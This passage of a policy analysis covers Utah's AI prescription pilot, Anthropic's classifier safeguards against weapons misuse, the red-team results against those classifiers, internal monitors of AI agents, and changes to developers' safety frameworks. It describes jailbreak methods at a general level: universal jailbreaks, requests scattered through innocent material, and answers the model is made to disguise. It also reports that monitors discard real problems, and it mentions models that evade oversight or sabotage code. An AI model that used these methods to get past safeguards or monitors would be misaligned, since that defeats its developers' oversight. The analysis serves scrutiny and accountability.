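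The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also said the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

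The officials' reply is persuasive about the first phase, but the board's medical argument matters most in the later phases, when a patient can receive the drug before any doctor has looked at the request. For those phases, the officials answered that the AI must carry out a full assessment, that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the pilot would advance only after it had shown consistent safety. The last assurance would be stronger if they published the safety threshold the pilot must meet to advance.

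The board has since gained more influence. It set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals, and Nolla says it worked with the board before its own launch. Its role is still advisory, so the office and the division can approve a pilot that the board opposes.

Another objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Doctronic answers that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. This comparison is fair if the AI replaces a quick signature, but weaker if it replaces a check-up. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The contract changes listed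 in the office's FAQ do not include that condition.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA's permission, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. The office responds to such concerns by saying that its agreements affect only state rules and leave FDA's authority intact, which is true but answers neither question. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. FDA could still decide to intervene, and the state's agreement would not protect a company if it did.

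## Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse and the laws that now cover them

Doctronic's safety plan became binding because Utah made it part of a contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started with a voluntary policy of applying stronger safeguards to any model that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. It first activated those safeguards in May 2025. Laws in California and the European Union now make parts of such promises enforceable.

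### From a capability threshold to a required standard

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, according to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments. The capability threshold that mattered in 2025, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

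A model at this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a deployment standard to counter misuse by users and a security standard to counter theft of the model's weights. As Anthropic summarised the rule, ASL-3 also applies to a model that the company has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic had that doubt about Claude Opus 4. It had judged the model's predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but released it under ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

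The deployment standard requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". This wording is about as open-ended as the AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness, but the policy divides the requirement into seven criteria, and Anthropic mapped each one to specific measures.

| Criterion | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Consultation with biosecurity experts |
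| Defence in depth | Real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, rewards for reporting weaknesses, searches of online forums for known attacks |
| Red teaming | Attacks by testers during research, before release and afterwards |
| Rapid remediation | Retraining the classifiers on newly found attacks within days or weeks |
| Monitoring | Later review of conversations, reward programme, forum searches |
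| Trusted users | Exemptions for organisations that Anthropic has vetted |
| Third-party environments | The same classifiers and access rules on partners' platforms |

The mapping shows which activity serves which criterion, but it does not define what counts as passing. A footnote in the policy explains that the red-teaming criterion deliberately leaves open how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have and what result counts as a failure. The monitoring criterion calls for Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. The mapping lists measures for gathering evidence but does not specify what value would be too high. Anthropic itself judged that the measures were sufficient.

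### How the classifiers work

The classifiers are separate language models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and prohibited content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
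2. A language model writes large numbers of sample conversations in each category. Software then translates and rephrases them and adds known methods of attack.
3. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these samples, together with harmless conversations.
4. In use, one classifier checks the user's input. Another reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after each fragment of a word, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

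At first, the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards for most questions in a field. Anthropic concentrated on these because experts told it that building a biological weapon involves many difficult steps, so an amateur would need reliable, detailed answers over a long period.

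In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out a gap in that reasoning. A capable attacker might be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single answer could then help substantially. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would record that answer as a success for the safeguards.

### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to all ten prohibited questions. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and counted it as harmful if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had found such a method. When the grader required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best attempt got six answers.

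One report first looked like a complete success, but the cause was the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more fragments of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the whole system as well as the classifier.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team trained new classifiers, this time on chemical weapons, and tested them with automated attacks. The protected model refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, while the 0.38-point increase was measured with the new classifiers, so these results do not show that a single system was both hard to break and tolerable to use.

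### Cheaper classifiers and fewer refusals

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that further testing had found weaknesses in the original design. Some attacks scattered a request through innocent material. Others made the model disguise its answer, so a classifier that read only the answer could not tell what it meant.

Such attacks also make a model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. This loss limits what an attacker gains, but since it varies between attacks, someone might find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

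Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. To save compute, they then added a less compute-intensive first classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a better one. The final version screens with a probe, a simple calculation on the signals that Claude already produces internally while writing.

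| System | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost, with the exchange classifier as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | About 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 1 |
| Two-stage screening | 5 in 569,000 attempts | About 0.19 |
| Two-stage screening with probes | Lowest rate of the four | Less than 0.025 |

An attack counts as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight prohibited questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. By this measure the exchange classifier was about twice as robust as its predecessor, but the numbers are so small that a split at least this favourable would arise by chance about one time in four if the two systems were equally strong. Testers also took longer to find universal jailbreaks for the exchange classifier. They found one after 100 hours, compared with four for the old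 system after an average of 27 hours each.

The fall in cost is much clearer. The final version also flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that recorded its decisions without blocking any requests. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no attacker got answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's.

Nobody in the reward programme fully broke the two-stage system without probes, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers from its own models, suggests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, finds new jailbreaks far better than Anthropic's other channels do. Whether a company's own tests find a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the testers' skill and patience as well as on the classifier.

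### Moving the boundary for Fable 5

By June 2026 the models were more dangerous and Anthropic had renamed its thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

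Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests. The system hands flagged requests to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, instead of refusing them. Students and doctors with ordinary questions also got the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision by arguing that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months.

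On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, Opus 5. Requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because the same work can be used for medicine or weapons.

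The 85% figure measures only false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how often such requests were missed before or after the change. This matters because Akhtyamov's simulated credit agent also cut its false alarms, in some runs by missing most of the people it should have flagged. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the exact miss rate from attackers, but it could still show the rate to an outside evaluator, who could publicly confirm that it had not risen.

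The filter remains in place on newer models. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its current model, says that flagged biology and cybersecurity requests often go to less capable models, that affected researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, and that the company keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

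### Eleven months with the filters off

From May 2025, when the safeguards launched, until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An attacker among them would not have needed a jailbreak. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many with checks that could not have stopped even a CB-1 attacker. These details come from the August Risk Report, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

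The cause was a software label meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no logs for the monitoring intended to catch the classifiers' failures.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

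This review is weakest on the red-teaming conversations. Anthropic accepts that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker, and that a red-teaming job would have given the attacker access. The attacker's questions would have looked like ordinary red-teaming work. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 conversations contains nothing worrying, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be worrying, at 95% confidence, and reading the other 348 would not take long.

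The gap also undermined Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the biological and chemical risk as very low but "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since changed that rating to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. All the published tests measured how hard it is to get through the classifiers, and none measured how much traffic bypassed them. A simple check would be to send a harmless test phrase through every route to the model each day and confirm that the classifier flags it.

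### What California requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces California's law, SB 53, to an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

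Each of these developers must publish a framework that describes how it:

- sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that evades oversight
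- draws on recognised standards and makes sure that staff follow the framework

The framework must also cover revisions and the response to safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

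Under SB 53, a company writes its own rules and must then follow them. The law does not set capability thresholds or limit how often a classifier may fail. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* notes that 16 companies had already promised such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that the law gives those promises "legal teeth".

SB 53's penalties are small. A developer that fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about these matters faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so people harmed by a breach cannot sue under SB 53. Holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, although outsiders can see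 when they do because the frameworks are public.

### What the EU code adds

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets out how to do this. The code covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

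For each of these risks, a signatory defines *risk tiers* based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The signatory also writes *acceptance criteria*, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method is sound. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.

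The decision must include a *safety margin* for what the signatory may have got wrong. A model can improve after its tests, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards. This margin matters for Anthropic's June judgement on Mythos 5. CB-1 and CB-2 look like the kind of tiers the code requires, with one reached and the other not. But if a company is unsure whether a model has reached the higher tier, a reasonable margin would include preparing that tier's safeguards.

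Engineers use "safety margin" differently from the code. In Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 filter, it means the requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless. Narrowing this margin in August made the filter less cautious. Whether the model's overall risk still had an adequate margin in the code's sense depends on the harmful requests that were missed, the classifiers that were bypassed and the accuracy of the capability tests, which a count of wrongly blocked students does not measure.

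The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process or the signatory has searched and found nobody suitable. If the signatory finds nobody, it must treat the lack of outside evaluation as a further source of uncertainty. SB 53 is weaker because it requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers sample wording for a framework based mainly on the code, with placeholders for a developer to fill in.

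Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and none exists for general-purpose models. A company can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can disagree. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

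### Which duties the classifiers help to meet

Anthropic published its own mapping, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. It explains how the company evaluates and reduces each risk and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic also maintains its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The policy can therefore include commitments that are not in the framework, which California enforces, so readers have to compare the two to see which commitments are binding.

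Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. As a result, no official text links the classifiers to a particular duty. The classifiers cover a fairly narrow part of what SB 53 and the EU code require.

| Duty | What the classifiers contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds or risk tiers | Nothing | Capability tests and a judgement about the results |
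| Apply safeguards against weapons misuse | The main safeguard for biology | Coverage of every route to the model |
| Show that safeguards withstand attack (EU code) | Published red-team results | A pass mark, and a rate of missed requests |
| Allow a safety margin (EU code) | Some protection if a model is more capable than its tests showed | An estimate of the uncertainty in those tests |
| Use outside evaluators | Something for them to attack | Access, independence and publication |
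| Protect model weights | Nothing | Security controls |
| Manage internal use and loss of control | Very little | Monitoring of AI agents inside the company |
| Report incidents and revise the framework | Some of the raw data | Procedures and named staff |

A failure in the row on model weights would also defeat the safeguards in the row on misuse, because the classifiers run beside the model and a thief with the weights could run it without them. The ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. thezvi objects that this is no longer good enough for models as capable as the current ones. Anthropic also thought an unprotected Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a group that includes governments with their own weapons programmes.

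The contractor gap lasted about three months after SB 53 took effect. Whether it broke the law depends on what the compliance framework promised for those platforms and on whether the attorney general wanted to pursue it. The correction of the February risk rating is unlikely to count as a false statement, because the law exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption is sensible, since the risk of a penalty for every corrected rating would give companies a reason not to look for their mistakes.

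### Checks on Anthropic's risk ratings

Besides weapons misuse, Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reported that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The biology classifiers are little help against misalignment because they screen for content about pathogens, and a model could quietly sabotage code without producing any.

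Anthropic relies partly on monitors that examine what AI agents do inside the company. The first stage flags suspicious actions, and the second filters out false alarms before staff review about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discards most of the real problems. The monitors also do not cover all internal use. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

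METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low.

In September, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Fable 5.1 were consistent with a rating of "low" for the same risk.

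Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review was largely favourable but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticised Anthropic for withholding all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A review by one of the models under assessment does not replace an independent one, and the public cannot judge the withheld incident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governance bodies, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by mid-August.

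Anthropic also has to revisit its ratings whenever a more capable model comes into use. It was already using one internally, Model 2, which The Next Web describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests.

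## How frontier developers revise their own thresholds

SB 53 and the EU code hold AI developers to safety frameworks that the developers write and can revise. When a new model approaches a capability threshold, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, as its framework requires, or it can change the framework. Outsiders usually learn of such a change from the developer's own description. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those descriptions leave out.

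Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and the accompanying changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

### How the study counts a change

A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, in wording from "must" down to "may". Zhu matched each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu grouped new commitments separately. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

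A change is material if it alters at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how firmly it binds the developer
- what the developer must disclose
- what follows from a given test result

For each material change, which excludes rewording and renumbering, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Four cases show the possible answers.

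| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a model that reaches its "high" risk level | To release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | To discuss improvements to the framework every six months | To do so at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
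| OpenAI | To keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments | A discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Does not mention it | Silent |
| xAI | To deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | Acceptance criteria with no figure | None published | No changelog |

The study reports two rates for each revision. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. If a developer announced A changes, partly announced P and left S silent, then

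strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S).

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. It fully announced 14 of them, partly announced 10 and did not announce 3. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 13/27 (0.48), and the lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced ones, is 3/27 (0.11). This strict rate was the best in the study, but DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten commitments it strengthened and none of the six it weakened.

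### What the developers left out

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
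| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Meta also replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones, so two people citing "version 1.1" could have meant different commitments.

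Longer accounts were not much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent by the strict measure. OpenAI's account had fewer than 2,000 words but listed twelve separate items, and a somewhat smaller share of its changes were silent. Across the eight revisions, this share tended to fall as the number of listed items rose, though eight revisions are too few to establish the pattern.

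Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it elsewhere. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the weakened, removed or moved commitments would make up just under half of all changes. The 75% alone is therefore not a measure of how much weaker the frameworks are overall, or evidence that developers mostly remove commitments. Meta, for example, added 57 commitments in one revision.

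Weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings by the strict measure (70% compared with 52%), but there was practically no difference by the lenient measure (33% compared with 30%). Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the general area of a weakened commitment as of a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear how the weakened commitment had changed. By the strict measure, weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. If neither direction were more likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in 14.

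### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model coded the changes first, and Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed the results, starting with the doubtful cases. Further runs of Claude models served as checks. Software confirmed that the quotations matched the documents, but the codes still depend on Zhu's rules and on models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

The models' codes agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether the developer had announced a change. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a sample of 33 changes, two models not used in the earlier coding scored 0.59 and 0.60 against the final codes, both below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and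 the gap between 70% and 52% depends on that distinction.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops to 49% if all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change, and one announced change is enough for the whole section to count as announced.

The study's firmest result is that a reader who relies on the developers' accounts will miss a large share of the changes. The study has no comparable data from other industries, so it cannot show whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting changes. Zhu stresses that it also gives no evidence about motive. The people who write a changelog may describe the changes they worked on and overlook the rest.

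### Anthropic gives up its promise to hold back alone

Anthropic made the largest revision in the study, and its explanation was one of the most open. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training looked as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause until that standard was in place. These commitments did not depend on what competitors did.

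Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced them with two sets of measures. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do. The second is more demanding and recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

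Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Longer studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

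These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

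Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, where the pressure to release is likely to be strongest. Anthropic says it might pause even then, but it has not committed to that.

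The announcement made the main change clear, but some smaller ones were easier to miss. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. It also moved its commitments on security audits to its Frontier Compliance Framework without mentioning the move in its account of version 3.0. The old text called for independent checks of the company's threat models and for attacks by renowned outside experts, while the new text calls more generally for regular testing and independent review. An auditor who started from version 3.0 would not know about the earlier detail.

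Outside opinion on the revision was mixed. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep. It welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

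When companies' safety commitments depend on one another's conduct, the obligations of the rest can loosen if one company backs away from its own. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company weigh the extra risk from its model against what competitors have already released.

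### A research threshold loses its number

DeepMind changed only a few words in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the model must already have been used this way, and the substantial acceleration is measured "from historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

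Suppose progress on some index averaged 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the 2020–2024 average, so it meets the old example. Under the new wording, DeepMind could treat 2025 as part of the historical record and find that progress in 2026 was only a third faster than the year before. Whether the threshold applies could therefore depend on the choice of baseline year.

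The deletion of "can or" is stronger evidence of weakening than the loss of "2x". By Zhu's own rules, a figure introduced by "e.g." is an illustration, so dropping it would not by itself be material. Without "can or", the definition no longer covers a model that could double the pace of research but that nobody has yet used to do so. The threshold now applies only after the acceleration, so it no longer allows a warning beforehand.

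Anthropic has kept a number in its equivalent threshold but has had trouble applying it. The threshold is met if AI could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a measure of effective scale that ordinarily grows by a factor of 9 in a year would instead grow by a factor of 81.

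Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, AI tools that merely offset a slowdown do not meet the threshold. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect AI research that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, and that a steady rate is not evidence of this. The reasoning is sensible, but the revision excludes a case that someone might reasonably have counted before.

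The exact wording soon mattered, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

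On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders cannot check the judgement because some of the forecasts are confidential. The judgement matters because Anthropic's promises to delay, and its duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply only to models that cross this threshold.

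### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over the text. The officer is also responsible for implementing the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models, so the same person helps write the thresholds and decide whether a model may go ahead under them.

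Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. That review can catch a change the board never approved, but it does not assess whether an approved change was wise. The trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of risk reports, and to approve the reviewers, only in April 2026.

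DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can now tell less about who decides. When a framework names the body responsible, a regulator knows whose minutes to request, although naming the body does not make it independent.

### What the law requires after a revision

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The law does not define "material modification". The EU code requires signatories to assess their framework at least once every twelve months. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office must receive the update within five business days. Neither set of rules requires a regulator to approve the change.

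A developer can satisfy both requirements without listing each change. A justification gives the reason for a revision, and one reason can cover dozens of changes. The EU changelog must also explain how the framework changed, but a general description may be enough. Microsoft's line about adjusting its update cadence "to align with regulatory obligations" gives the reason for a change and its subject, but omits that discussions required every six months are now required only every twelve. Twelve months is the interval in the EU code, which suggests how a legal minimum can lower a voluntary standard.

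The duties have not yet made revisions noticeably clearer. By the strict measure, 60% of the changes were silent in the three revisions published before SB 53 took effect, compared with 67% in the five published afterwards. This increase is not enough to conclude that the law made things worse, because there are so few revisions and the two groups cover different companies.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes an itemised changelog, which the law does not require. The document had been through four versions by July 2026.

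| Version | Date | Main changes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories and added early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again to match the Responsible Scaling Policy |

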